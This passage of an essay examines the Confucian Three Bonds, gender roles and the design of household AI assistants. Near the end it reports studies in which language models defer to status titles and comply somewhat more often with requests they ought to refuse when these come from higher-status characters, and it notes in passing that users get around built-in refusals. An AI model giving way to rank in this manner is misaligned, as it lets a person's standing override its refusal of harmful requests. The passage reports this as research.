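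Chapter 53 pairs ruler, father and husband with *yang*, the active and warming side of nature, and minister, son and wife with *yin*, the receptive side. Its author concludes that the "three *gang* of the kingly way" can be sought in heaven. The relation is reciprocal, since neither side can accomplish anything without the other. But the *yin* partner should not start a joint undertaking alone or take the credit at the end, and according to another passage in the book, the ruler gets the credit for everything good and the minister the blame for everything bad. The scheme also gives rank a new foundation. Confucius had told a duke how to behave toward his ministers, whereas here rank is part of nature, so a minister who objects to his position is objecting to the natural order.

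Other parts of the book limit the ruler. Chapter 25 states that heaven did not create the people for the king's sake but set up the king for theirs, and it defends Tang and Wu, the rebels whom Han Fei had condemned. This Han work can therefore be read as supporting both a cosmic justification for rank and a right to remove a tyrant.

The *Baihutong* is an imperial document. In 79 CE Emperor Zhang summoned scholars to the White Tiger Hall to settle the meaning of the classics, and the historian Ban Gu is traditionally said to have compiled the results. Its chapter on the Three Bonds quotes the head-rope formula from an earlier text. The *Baihutong* defines a ruler as someone who can bring a community together and a father as a carpenter's square, meaning a standard for his sons. It also extends remonstrance to subordinates in all three pairs. Elsewhere it says that a father who kills his son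 deserves death, because heaven gives life to everyone and a father does not own his children.

The rules on leaving the relationship are less generous, and they differ by role. A minister whose ruler will not listen may resign, which leaves the bad ruler isolated. A son whose father will not listen must follow him, weeping. A wife may not leave her husband for behaving badly, on the grounds that earth does not leave heaven, but she may leave if he does something as monstrous as killing her parents. The son's rule is a difficulty for the accretion thesis, because Ban Gu took it from the *Book of Rites* rather than inventing it for the emperor's benefit.

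### Tu's two Confucianisms

The best-known version of the accretion thesis in English is by the Confucian philosopher Tu Wei-ming. In a 1998 essay, he argues that the Five Relations are the substance of Confucian self-cultivation and that the Three Bonds are a Legalist doctrine. On his account, Han scholar-officials turned an ethic into a political ideology and used the Three Bonds for "symbolic control". He calls the Three Bonds the "least defensible legacy of Confucian ethics" and an oppressive system that undermines the weak, the young and women. The historian Hsiao Kung-chuan had earlier written, more harshly, that Song and Ming Confucians who promoted the Three Bonds were unknowingly serving Han Fei and "acknowledging a bandit to be their father". Pines suspects that Hsiao attacked the Legalists so fiercely partly to discredit this Neo-Confucian teaching.

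Tu is right that the earliest known version of the doctrine is in a Legalist book, although its name and the head-rope formula came later. The Guodian manuscript, which scholars had only just begun to study when he wrote, supports his account of the ruler's rise. But he separates the Five Relations from the Three Bonds too sharply. Mencius said the people should be taught the Five Relations just after defending their society's ranks on other grounds, and Ban Gu attached remonstrance to the Three Bonds.

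### Wang's head rope

Tu's most thorough critic, the philosopher Huaiyu Wang, traces the problem to the word "bond". In *Between Hierarchy of Oppression and Style of Nourishment*, Wang (2016) proposes translating *gang* as "norm". He argues that "bond" suggests shackles, but *gang* describes how a net's main rope relates to its smaller cords, not how the net relates to the fish. In early texts the word often refers to people whose conduct gives others something to follow, such as King Wen of Zhou. "The father is the *gang* of the son" then means that the father must set an example. On this reading, the Three Bonds require superiors to be exemplars, the Five Relations list the norms for particular pairs, and both doctrines share a spirit of honour and reciprocity.

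Wang claims that no Confucian text treats disobedience to an unjust order as a breach of *gang*, and that many blame the superior. In one story, an old woman of Quwo, in the state of Wei, tells the king that he is disrupting the three *gang* because he means to marry his own son's bride. She holds none of the high positions in the doctrine but invokes it against the king, which is hard to reconcile with a teaching of blind submission. The wedding ritual that Ban Gu records is also hard to reconcile with such a teaching, because the husband unties his bride's hair ribbon himself, a task that normally fell to a maid.

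Translating *gang* as "norm" helps the doctrine as a whole less than Wang hopes. The head rope moves the other cords without being moved by them. Likewise, if the father is the son's norm, the son is not the father's. "Norm" arguably makes the relation more unequal, because the son now has to look to his father for his standard as well as his orders. Wang found only one passage in which *gang* means "to tie", and he counts it as an example of education, though it concerns an official who trains wild horses with a harness.

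Wang's other main claim is that the superior's authority is provisional, since only virtue justifies it. In the family, though, a father seems to keep his authority even when he sets a bad example. Wang accepts that a son whose protests fail may have to carry out an improper command, because father and son are two parts of one body. He also accepts that Confucians allowed the removal of a tyrant only as a last resort and never clearly gave individuals a right to rebel.

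The historian Chen Yinque, whom Wang quotes with approval, compared the Three Bonds to Plato's Ideas, perfect forms that actual things only imitate. In Chen's example, a minister serving Li Yu, a tenth-century ruler better at poetry than government, should hope that he becomes like Liu Xiu, who restored the Han. Because the minister is loyal to what a ruler ought to be, he can criticise Li Yu by a very high standard, but the same loyalty keeps him in Li Yu's service.

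Wang also responds to Stephen Angle, who finds oppression in the early texts as well. Angle defines oppression as structural limits on how a group can develop, which covers Mencius's division between those who work with their minds and those who work with their strength. Wang doubts that such limits are oppressive when the people under them are content with their functions. Contentment is a weak test for people to use, and it would be a worse one for a household assistant, which would mistake a daughter-in-law's long silence for a sign that nothing was wrong.

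He also reads the *Luxuriant Dew* too charitably. He writes that its author is equivocal about whether a woman can rank above a lower-placed man, and cites a line in chapter 43 to show that *yin* and *yang* shift with the situation. But the sentence just before that line states that even the lowliest man is *yang* and even the noblest woman is *yin*.

### The May Fourth answer

Wang traces the modern hostility to the Three Bonds to the New Culture Movement, a campaign against tradition that began in 1915 and contributed to the student protests of 4 May 1919. Chen Duxiu, who later helped found the Chinese Communist Party, was the movement's leading critic of the bonds. In 1916 he argued that if the ruler is the *gang* of the people, the father of the son and the husband of the wife, then the people, the son and the wife are all appendages with no independent personality. He knew an earlier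 form of the accretion thesis, which blamed the Three Bonds on Song dynasty scholars, but he replied that the bonds were the root of Confucius's own teaching and that a republic could not honour Confucius and leave them out.

The May Fourth critics were right that rank was part of Confucian teaching from the beginning. They had much less evidence that the early teachers wanted subordinates without a will of their own. Xunzi, the last great Confucian before the empire, told ministers to follow the Way rather than the ruler, and sons to follow *yi* (rightness) rather than the father.

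A more careful version of the charge concerns how the early masters handled conflicts between duties. Liu Qingping (2009), in *To Become a Filial Son, a Loyal Subject, or a Humane Person?*, grants that Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi tried to harmonize humane love, filial piety and loyalty, but he thinks they put filial piety or loyalty first when these conflicted with humane love. If he is right, *ren* fails to limit roles in the cases where a limit is needed, and this problem was already present in Confucian teaching before the Han.

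Philosophers in this debate most often cite *Analects* 13.18. A governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for sons and sons for fathers. He does seem to put family ahead of humane concern for the sheep's owner. But the father covers for the son as well, so the passage is better evidence of partiality toward family than of submission to rank. A machine that followed it might hide a grandson's theft from the neighbours and still have no reason to cancel his mother's class.

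### Recent defences

Several recent writers defend the Three Bonds themselves, a defence that the accretion thesis was meant to make unnecessary. Azuma (2020), in *朱子学再考* ("Reconsideration of Zhu Xi's Thought"), says that reading the doctrine as absolute subjection seems to have been common in East Asia, but argues from the sources that the doctrine was not so authoritarian or repressive. Zhou (2016), in *“三纲”说的原始要义及其现代评价* ("The Original Meaning and Modern Evaluation of the 'Three Bonds'"), distinguishes a sense of the term that merely names three relationships from one that makes the superior the *gang*. Zhou keeps the difference between leader and follower but bases each party's part on *yi*. Bin Song (2016), in *Why The 'May Fourthers' Were Wrong About Ruism (Confucianism)*, goes furthest, holding that practising the Three Bonds requires only the independent spirit of individuals. He adds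 that much of the resistance to his efforts to promote Confucianism in America has come from Chinese Americans.

Fang Zhaohui, of Tsinghua University, has defended the doctrine at the greatest length. He takes it to mean that people should put the larger whole before themselves. He returned to its history in *试论“三纲”的两种含义及其历史演变* (2020) ("The Two Different Meanings of the Three Cardinal Guides"). The philosopher Li Cunshan answered him with a version of the accretion thesis, arguing that Han Confucians developed the Three Bonds to adapt to institutions inherited from the Qin empire, so a modern Confucian can give them up and keep the permanent teaching. Fang's reading also has a practical difficulty, because somebody has to say what the larger whole requires, and the eldest member will usually do so in a family that defers to them.

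### What a designer can leave out

Judging by the texts, the accretion thesis is about half true. The slogan and its cosmological justification came late, and the ruler became more important relative to the father. But the ranking of the three pairs and the rule that a son must eventually yield to his father both predate the empire.

For a designer who writes norms by hand, the date of a text matters less than the condition attached to the duty. In the notation of Williams and colleagues, let `A` be the superior, `B` the subordinate and `γ` the action ordered. Han Fei's version needs only the order:

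`{superior_of(A, B), subordinate_of(B, A)} ∧ {orders(A, γ)} ⇒ do(B, γ)`

The more demanding reading of *Analects* 3.19 adds the superior's conduct to the conditions:

`{superior_of(A, B), subordinate_of(B, A)} ∧ {orders(A, γ), observes_li(A, B)} ⇒ do(B, γ)`

Under the second norm, `B` has no duty to obey an order from someone who treats `B` with contempt. A separate norm requiring `A` to observe *li* would make the duties reciprocal, but `B` would still have to obey when treated with contempt.

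Suppose the household assistant treats the grandfather as the son's rule in the *Book of Rites* treats a father. It tells him three times that the Tuesday class matters to his daughter-in-law, and then deletes the class. The assistant has followed a pre-imperial text and remonstrated faithfully, but she still misses the class. A designer who prefers the conditional reading of *Analects* 3.19 has a respectable Confucian basis for it, but has to choose it because it is the better rule. Age cannot decide between the two readings, because both interpret the same sentence.

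The designer of a language model cannot choose its texts so neatly, because a model trained on two thousand years of Chinese writing and its translations has learned the Three Bonds along with the *Analects*, often from the same page. In *Analects* 2.23 Confucius remarks that each dynasty took over the rituals of the one before. The Han commentator Ma Rong explained that they took over the Three Bonds and the five constant virtues, and Zhu Xi repeated this explanation in the edition that candidates for office studied for centuries. A model told to follow Confucius and ignore Han doctrine must therefore separate two layers of teaching that generations of commentators joined.

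Corrections by historians may not help much either. Even if Azuma is right that absolute subjection is a misreading, it is a common one, and a model learns common readings whether or not they are correct. The same training text includes Chen Duxiu's attacks, Tu's criticism and a century of argument against the doctrine, which could push a model away from subjection. Nobody can work out from the history alone which influence will be stronger when a grandfather asks for dinner at six.

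## Family roles and gender

The grandfather outranks his daughter-in-law both as an elder and as a man, so their disagreement about Tuesday's dinner can't separate age from gender. A disagreement between her and her husband would isolate gender better, since he is about her age and the Three Bonds place him above her only because he is the husband.

### Inner and outer

The philosopher Li-Hsiang Lisa Rosenlee explains in *Gender in Confucian Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) that classical Chinese had no word for women apart from their place in a family. The earliest etymological dictionary treats *nü*, "woman", as a synonym of *fu*, "married woman". On this account, people became men and women by learning family roles, mostly through ritual. In the *Book of Songs*, a newborn boy gets a sceptre to play with and a newborn girl a weaving tile. In the *Nei Ze*, boys and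 girls stop sitting on the same mat at seven. At ten, boys go out to study with teachers, while girls stay home to learn cooking, weaving and compliance.

The two children are heading for different spheres. *Nei*, the inner sphere, is the household, and *wai*, the outer sphere, includes advanced learning, friendship and public office. Confucians revered mothers and thought a secure world depended on harmonious households. But the outer sphere was much larger, and a woman needed a special reason to enter it.

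At a wedding described in the *Book of Rites*, the groom first acts as a servant, handing the bride the strap that helps her into the carriage, to show the respect he owes her. He then walks through the gate ahead of her, and she follows his lead from then on. As Rosenlee points out, his lead does not depend on ability, merit or age. The wife's position is unusually permanent because she can never become a husband, whereas a son may become a father and a clerk may become a minister.

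A woman could not make up for this outside the family either, because she could reach the outer sphere only through male relatives, for instance as the mother of an emperor. When King Wu boasted of ten capable ministers, Confucius counted only nine, because one of them was a woman.

### The Three Obediences and Ban Zhao

Under the Three Obediences (*sancong*), which are separate from the Three Bonds, a woman follows her father in youth, her husband in marriage and her son in widowhood. Rosenlee prefers to translate *cong* as "following" or "dependency", because Confucian mothers had a great deal of power over their grown sons. In one story, Mencius's widowed mother overrules him about his own marriage, although the doctrine, read literally, required her to follow him. Mencius is displeased with his wife for a lapse of propriety in their private room, and his mother tells him that the fault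 is his because he walked in without announcing himself.

Women often had to help maintain the system in return for this power. A wife's place in her husband's family depended on producing a male heir, and Rosenlee notes that women took part in female infanticide, concubinage and the taking of child brides for the sake of the male line. If the household with the calendar had a grandmother, she might insist on dinner at six more firmly than her husband does, and an assistant that checked only for men giving orders to women would miss this.

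Ban Zhao (c. 45–117 CE) wrote the most influential guide to these duties, *Admonitions for Women*. Her brother was Ban Gu, the historian associated with the *Baihutong*, and after he died the emperor summoned her to finish his history of the Han dynasty. She taught in the imperial library, where her pupils included the commentator Ma Rong, and later advised an empress dowager who ruled for an infant emperor. *Admonitions for Women* nevertheless recommends modesty, compliance and diligent service to the husband's family.

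In the book, Ban Zhao also argued for educating girls, reasoning that if a husband must lead with virtue and a wife must serve with virtue, both need to study. She cited the *Book of Rites* to support teaching girls to read at eight and giving them a classical education by fifteen, although its *Nei Ze* chapter provides for neither. Rosenlee thinks that a scholar of Ban Zhao's standing must have known this and misread the text on purpose.

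Later women used Ban Zhao as a precedent. In the Tang dynasty, the sisters Song Ruoxin and Song Ruozhao declined marriage proposals, taught at court and wrote an *Analects for Women*. In the sixteenth century a widow, Madame Liu, argued that daughters should come before sons. But the precedent was limited. Ban Zhao had a learned family and was widowed young, and even she had to present education as a way to serve men better. A machine that took its norms from her book alone would learn her advice without the example of her life, which a human reader can also consider.

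### Why deleting the insults is not enough

Women's lower position in Confucianism came from the roles open to them, so a designer could delete every insult to women from the texts a machine learns from, keep all the praise of mothers, and leave that position unchanged. The obvious passage to delete is *Analects* 17.25, where Confucius complains that women and petty people are hard to deal with. But Rosenlee finds no Confucian doctrine that women are inferior by nature, and contrasts this with Western philosophers from Socrates to Kant.

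Roger Ames, a founder of role ethics, made the harshest version of this criticism with David Hall. In the 1990s they wrote that Chinese sexism denied women the possibility of becoming human beings, and called it "brutal in the extreme". The charge is especially serious for a philosophy of roles. If a person has no self underneath their roles, a woman cannot appeal to a rational soul that she shares with men, and barring her from a role takes away part of what she could become.

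The philosopher Ann Pang-White develops the criticism in a symposium with Angle, Mattice and colleagues (2023), *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate between Confucian Role Ethics and Virtue Ethics?* She argues that people with power decide how a society structures its roles, so a role ethics that works within a patriarchal structure cannot free women from it. Even if a woman feels fulfilled in her role, its unequal demands still cause needless suffering.

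This is a strong reply to Peimin Ni's defence that roles have no fixed content. A family can come to think of a daughter-in-law as someone who takes classes, but the grandfather has more say than she does over whether that happens. Pang-White also quotes Ames's admission, in the epilogue to his book on role ethics, that Confucians need "more abstract regulative ideals such as courage and justice" to judge whose claims count.

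### Care, friendship and virtue

One answer to the feminists is that Confucianism already resembles care ethics, a feminist theory that puts concern for others above autonomy and rules. Williams and colleagues cite Pang-White's view that care ethicists and Confucians both value affectionate bonds, adapt care to the situation and see family and government as inseparable. Rosenlee adds that Confucians treated care as a task for rulers. Mencius wanted a good king to provide first for widowers, widows, orphans and the childless.

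However, philosophers such as Claudia Card and Marilyn Friedman warned early on that an ethic of care may increase the demand for women's caring labour. The household assistant could thank the daughter-in-law warmly after every clinic trip and still assign her the next one.

Rosenlee accepts this criticism and proposes a larger change, which she calls Confucian feminism. She would replace the husband-wife relation in the Five Relations with friendship. The norm between spouses would be trust (*xin*) instead of separate functions (*bie*), and each would help the other become a better person. The proposal is Confucian because friendship is already on Mencius's list. It also gives wives a role that the inner sphere largely denied them and fits same-sex couples.

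Rosenlee argues against spouses dividing the housework equally, because good friends do not keep a scoresheet and a 50/50 rule makes marriage feel like a transaction. This is appealing for two people who know each other well, but it is riskier if a machine helps run the house, since a couple who never keep track of the chores may not notice that one of them does nearly everything. Couples need some way to detect exploitation if they are to follow her rule against exploiting a friend.

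Pang-White keeps the family roles but wants virtues to correct them. Her example is chastity (*zhen*). The word occurs 111 times in the *Book of Changes*, where it means being correct and firm, and only five of those passages give advice specific to women. It became mainly a female virtue in the first century BCE, when the scholar Liu Xiang praised chaste wives as models for loyal ministers. By the Ming and Qing dynasties, some widows were mutilating or killing themselves in its name. Pang-White applies the virtue of reciprocity (*shu*), which forbids people to impose on others what they would not want themselves, so men who would not accept such a demand may not make it of women. The philosopher Hu Shih made much the same argument against one-sided chastity in 1918.

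Pang-White's treatment of filial piety is more helpful to a daughter-in-law than the *Nei Ze*, but it leaves a gap in the care of her own parents. Pang-White quotes Madame Liu's principle that sons and daughters owe their parents the same care because parents work equally hard to raise both. Madame Liu also says that a son and his wife should care for his parents in the same way. But the *Analects for Women*, which Pang-White also quotes, tells a girl to look after her own parents while she lives at home and her husband's parents once she has married. If both spouses follow this advice, they will both look after his parents, and her parents may have no one to care for them.

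The other members of the symposium doubt that the theory is complete. Stephen Angle, who has a reform programme of his own, asks whether even a modernised role-based virtue ethics can satisfy feminists. Sarah Mattice wants Pang-White to give a central place to intersectional feminism, which examines how sex combines with other disadvantages such as race and class. Lili Zhang asks what should happen when a role and a virtue conflict. Pang-White replies that morality always depends on particular situations and is never perfect. This may be true of people, who can live with an unresolved conflict for years, but a scheduling program has to assign someone to each day even if the conflict is unresolved.

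### Wang's defence of yin and yang

Huaiyu Wang, who reads the Three Bonds as norms for superiors, also defends the pairing of husband with *yang* and wife with *yin*. He sees the two as forming a cycle of giving and sacrifice in which a lower position involves no contempt. He compares a household to a piece of music, in which some notes must be softer than others but no good musician despises the softer ones. Hall and Ames had listed Chinese characters for bad qualities that contain the sign for "woman". Wang finds this evidence weak and answers that the characters for "good" and "wonderful" contain the same sign.

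Wang responds to the criticism by suggesting that keeping women in the domestic sphere may be their "coronation", since it frees them from industrial labour and "dirty" power politics. He admits that the ideal Chinese woman has no self, but says that the ideal ruler has none either.

The musical comparison fails because a soft note, unlike a wife, has no plans of its own. Nor did the inner sphere free women from labour, since girls in the *Nei Ze* learned weaving at ten. The ruler, the husband and the wife all practise selflessness, but the ruler and the husband make the decisions and the wife carries them out. Wang grants that the theory has "a certain rigidity" because it never lets a wife rank above her husband, and that her role may need modification today. He is more persuasive when he argues that modern economies value paid work far above care. A scheduler designed to minimise time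 spent with the grandfather would reproduce that bias.

### People who fill their roles unusually

These replies are mostly about women as a group, while Kathleen Higgins's worry about conformity is about individuals who live their roles in unusual ways. Suppose the husband gave up his job to care for his father while his wife worked abroad. He would be a good son by most Confucian standards, but he would fit neither sphere.

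The tradition does allow exceptions. Hua Mulan, the legendary daughter who disguised herself as a man and went to war in her father's place, became a model of filial piety. But her family needed her to go, and a woman who joined the army because she liked it would have had a much weaker case. Rosenlee likewise found that women needed compelling reasons to cross the boundary of the inner sphere.

In *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Angle observes that the *Analects* calls for critical evaluation of how particular people fill their roles. Such criticism could protect or condemn a husband who stays at home with his father. It protects him only if the critic has a standard for telling an unusual son from a bad one, and the behaviour of most sons cannot provide it. A machine that learns from behaviour is prone to confuse the two because it may treat anything rare as a mistake. An assistant that had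 hardly ever seen a man do this might keep asking him when he was going back to work.

### "Spouse-spouse"

Williams and colleagues saw part of this problem when they designed their relations for robots in 2020. In a footnote, they rename the relation of husband and wife "spouse-spouse" and say that designers would have to re-evaluate what goes with it to avoid patriarchal norms, but they do not provide new norms. In their 2026 call for a feminist correction, Williams and Zhu still credit role ethics with avoiding the problematic history of deontology, the ethics of duties and universal rules. They present their work as a first step toward a feminist robot ethics.

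Leaving `husband_of` and `wife_of` out of the vocabulary removes one way to encode rank, as does leaving out `elder_of`. But a program can learn the same division of work without either word.

### The care schedule

Suppose the grandfather has had a hip operation and needs someone to take him to the clinic. Following the footnote, the designer treats the daughter-in-law and her husband only as each other's spouses. The machine has to work out who should take him.

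The simplest method is to learn from the calendar. During the grandmother's last illness, the family made 40 trips to the same clinic. D went on 34 of them (85 per cent) and H on 6. If M gives each new trip to the person who has usually gone, D gets every one, and a family habit that had exceptions becomes a fixed rule. After another 40 trips, D has made 74 out of 80, or 92.5 per cent, which gives M even stronger evidence that she usually goes.

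A more careful designer might forbid M to use past trips and give the job to whichever spouse has more free time:

`{spouse_of(X, Y), spouse_of(Y, X)} ∧ {needs_care(M, G), fewer_paid_hours(X, Y)} ⇒ accompany(X, G)`

Under this norm, the spouse who works fewer hours has to go, whether that is the husband or the wife. D works 25 hours a week and her husband, H, works 40, because she cut her hours when their son was small. She therefore has to go every time, and each trip makes it harder for her to work more. The division between inner and outer has returned as a difference in working hours. A tester who swapped only the couple's sexes would get the same answer and might conclude that the norm was fair, because the swap leaves that difference in place.

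M has inferred that D has a duty to take her father-in-law to the clinic, either from what she used to do or from a decision she made when her son was small and her father-in-law was healthy. Neither shows that she consented to take him. A defender of the schedule can say that it is also sensible, because somebody has to go, D has more time, and many couples would freely agree to the same arrangement. That would be a good answer if D and H had agreed to it.

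Filial piety, which JeeLoo Liu left out of the rules for robots, would actually help D here. On Madame Liu's reasoning, children owe their parents care because their parents worked to raise them, and G raised H. A designer could therefore write the duty this way:

`{child_of(H, G), parent_of(G, H)} ∧ {needs_care(M, G)} ⇒ accompany(H, G)`

H could still ask D to take a turn, but the machine would ask H first. If D's mother broke her hip next year, D would go to her under the same form of norm, which also fills the gap in the old advice to wives. This conflicts with the *Nei Ze*, under which D should serve her husband's parents as she served her own. The designer therefore has to choose between two Confucian sources, and can check the result only by counting who goes. The software should probably keep that count, although Rosenlee would not want spouses to keep one in a marriage.

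### What language models have learned

An assistant built on a language model has learned from far more families than the one it serves. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) examined what models write about people of different South Asian identities, in ten languages. Gender bias was sharpest in the to-do lists, which are very close to what the household assistant has to produce. Models tied Hindu women to domestic work whether they were single, married, divorced or widowed, and linked men only weakly to earning a living.

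Models give similar advice about jobs. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) examined which terms of employment four families of models told candidates to prioritize. Separately, 500 American adults rated how strongly each term suggested a traditional breadwinner or a caregiver. The differences between the models' advice to men and to women closely followed these ratings, with an absolute correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. Women who take such advice may end up with more flexible jobs and fewer paid hours, which is the same reason D was sent to the clinic under the neutral norm.

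*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) tested how models divided parenting time in scenarios based on Czech family law. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or PARENT1 and PARENT2, and one of them had a risk factor such as clinical depression. With the names, Eve received a larger share than Adam for nearly every risk factor. The answers were also uneven with the neutral labels. For one risk factor, in one set of results, an affected PARENT1 received no time and an affected PARENT2 received about 18 per cent. Since the labels give no information about either parent, some of Eve's advantage may come from the order in which the models read about the two.

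Models can also depict more traditional gender roles than those of the people they learned from. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generated pictures of household chores with data on how couples divide them. Couples typically share the job of making the bed, but several image models mostly showed women doing it.

The bias also depends on the task. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared language models with surveys of who does what in several countries. The models' answers followed each country's gender patterns when researchers asked directly, but the media they generated in local languages skewed toward men. A model that writes about devoted sons may therefore still assign clinic visits to the daughter-in-law, so a developer would have to test the schedule itself.

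Results for Chinese and Korean models are more encouraging, but they concern a different stereotype. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) measured how much more emotional models consider women than men, using standard deviations so that the results could be compared with people's own answers. The Korean model HyperCLOVA X, working in Korean, showed a gap of 0.16, against 0.41 among Koreans. DeepSeek, working in Chinese, showed a gap of 0.11, which is consistent with no stereotype, against 0.65 among people in Hong Kong. Training on Chinese or Korean text evidently does not make a model repeat everything readers of those languages believe about women. But emotionality is about temperament, and the Confucian division of labour never depended on a theory of women's temperament, so a model could consider D as calm as her husband and still assign her every clinic appointment.

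## Whether AI systems defer to status

When researchers tested language models for gender bias, nobody pressed the models for a particular answer, but family members do press their assistants, some harder than others. If language models already defer to people of higher standing, the grandfather could get his early dinner even though no designer wrote a norm about elders.

### Authority over a task and standing in general

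Every commercial assistant ranks the people who instruct it. Developers train language models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which sets whose instructions take precedence when they conflict. The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, normally ranks above the product's users. If the company behind the household assistant forbids it to order alcohol, neither the grandfather nor his daughter-in-law can get it to buy wine. The company's authority is functional and would pass to any company that bought the product.

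Two checks can distinguish deference to an office from deference to status. If an AI system is deferring to the office, it should give orders as much weight as before when a less distinguished person takes over. It should also give the office-holder's orders no extra weight when they concern something outside the task.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) includes the second check in its definition of hierarchy. It treats hierarchy as one of several functions a relationship can serve, alongside care and exchange. Hierarchy lets people with unequal authority coordinate to their mutual benefit, but only within a given context. A commander can give a soldier orders on the battlefield but cannot tell her how long to play video games when she is off duty.

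They think hierarchy can benefit both sides only if both have a stake in the outcome and are suited to their positions. The subordinate must carry out reasonable and ethical instructions competently and with due respect. The superior must earn trust, for instance by judging well, teaching subordinates and making use of what they contribute. That last condition resembles Confucius's advice to Duke Ding that a ruler should employ his ministers according to *li*.

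A machine in the lower position meets these conditions unevenly. It is quick, tireless and polite, but Earp and colleagues assume that it has no welfare and therefore no stake beyond its programmed goals. They also doubt that today's systems can exercise the critical judgment people expect of a human subordinate, who should, for example, refuse an order to harm civilians. Designers can build in refusals, and Earp and colleagues think they should. But users often find ways around these refusals, people disagree about what a machine should refuse, and designers can change the limits whenever they like. This supports the critics' claim that machines lack something that makes rank tolerable among people, though the analysis concerns AI relationships in general, not Confucian ones.

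An AI can also give people orders. Earp and colleagues compare such an AI to a child bossing her older siblings, who may play along but have no duty to obey. But people may come to defer to a system that is usually right, and the household might accept the grandfather's choice of dinner time because the machine announced it.

### KAIST's rule

The code of ethics for AI that the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) adopted in 2018 can lead an AI to defer to people's status rather than to the authority their function gives them. The code followed protests over KAIST's involvement in research on autonomous weapons. *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) reported that the university had also just set up a committee to study the ethical problems of AI. Under the code's third principle, an AI should follow "both explicit and implicit human intention". According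 to a note, if several people are involved, the AI should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

The note does not state who has "highest priority" or for what task. A reader could take the phrase in a purely functional sense, in which case a hospital robot would follow the nurse in charge of the ward. But a programmer has to decide, and age is easier to detect than responsibility for a task. The word "or" is also ambiguous. In the three-generation household, the grandfather might have the highest priority while the daughter-in-law, who talks to the assistant all day, has the closest relationship with it. Following implicit intentions makes the problem worse, since the assistant might move dinner before the grandfather complains. Adding "for the task at hand" to the note would remove much of the difficulty.

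In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) criticised the rule soon after it appeared. According to Heath's (2020) summary of the same title, Gal thinks the rule could reinforce existing power structures and discriminatory practices. It would then conflict with another set of South Korean guidelines from 2018, which ask developers to eliminate bias. Gal describes South Korea's general approach as a clear hierarchy of humans over machines, and the KAIST note also ranks humans relative to one another.

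Nothing in the wording of KAIST's code is specifically Confucian. The code also has little force, because a university cannot bind manufacturers. Even the national AI ethics principles that South Korea announced in August 2026 carry no sanctions, as the policy scholar Choi Kyoung-jin pointed out in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026). But the case of several people with different wishes is realistic for KAIST, which posts the code on the page of an AI institute that includes a centre for "intelligent digital companion" research. The centre works on conversational agents that recognise and express emotion.

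### Titles and orders

In a 1972 experiment, the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues paired enlisted men from the US Air Force and told each man that his partner held a different rank from his own. Both men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw each other's choices and chose again. Men who believed their partner outranked them changed their answers more often. Since rank doesn't affect how well someone can judge the rectangles, these men were deferring almost entirely to status.

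In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) repeated the experiment with language models and film reviews. Two models separately rated how positive a review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then learned each other's status, saw both ratings and could revise their own. Barkett counted any move of more than 0.01 toward the partner's first rating as deference. Barkett ran each pairing below about 500 times.

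| First model | Second model | First defers | Second defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-4.1-nano, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-4.1-nano, equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, senior | GPT-3.5-turbo, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, junior | GPT-3.5-turbo, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, equal | GPT-3.5-turbo, equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |

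Between identical copies, the title "junior trainee" raised deference by 15 percentage points compared with the equal pair, and the title "senior expert and team leader" lowered it by 18. The titles therefore affected the senior copy at least as much as the junior one.

When GPT-4.1-nano worked with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, both models gave way about three times in four, even after their titles were swapped. Barkett concludes that real differences in capability override titles, but the numbers do not fit this explanation very well. Without a difference in title, the stronger model gave way to the weaker one in 75.7 per cent of trials, far more often than it gave way to a copy of itself. If it could detect its partner's weakness, it should have given way less often. The reason may be that two copies of one model often start with the same rating, which leaves them no room to defer,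 while two different models usually disagree. If so, the results are sound for comparing titles within one pairing but not for comparing different pairings.

In a pilot study, Barkett first gave the models only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience. The gap between senior and junior was 6 points, which could be chance (p = .23). The large gap appeared only after the instructions named a leader and stated whose "judgment takes precedence". In Barkett's interpretation, a doctorate is information about the partner, whereas a statement about precedence is an order to the model. The models mostly obeyed that order but showed little of the airmen's response to rank alone.

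A family that only mentions the grandfather's age may therefore have less to fear than one whose assistant has written instructions to honour his judgment first. A Confucian designer might write such instructions. But both models, GPT-4.1-nano (April 2025) and GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), are old and small by current standards.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, come closer to testing status outside a task. They had six models act out conversations in fourteen pairs of unequal roles, including principal and teacher, bishop and priest, and head chef and sous chef. In one test, one character made a request that a model ought to refuse. The researchers compared how often the other character complied when the request came from a superior and when it came from a subordinate.

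Every model complied more often with the higher-status character, by between 2.0 and 3.7 percentage points. GPT-4.1 complied with 9.8 per cent of requests from the higher-status character and 6.1 per cent from the lower-status one, and GPT-5 with 7.4 and 5.2 per cent. The gaps are small, and even the most compliant model refused nearly nine in ten requests from a superior. But functional authority cannot explain all of the extra compliance, because many of the requests had nothing to do with the superior's job. In one example, a head chef, who can tell a sous chef what to cook but has no authority to demand a dirty joke, asks for one.

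The experiment is also ambiguous because whenever the character making the request rose in status, the one answering fell. The models may therefore have been portraying a timid subordinate more than respecting a superior. That would be good characterisation in fiction, but the difference matters less in an assistant whose designer has told it to live up to its role, because playing a deferential servant convincingly includes doing what the master wants.

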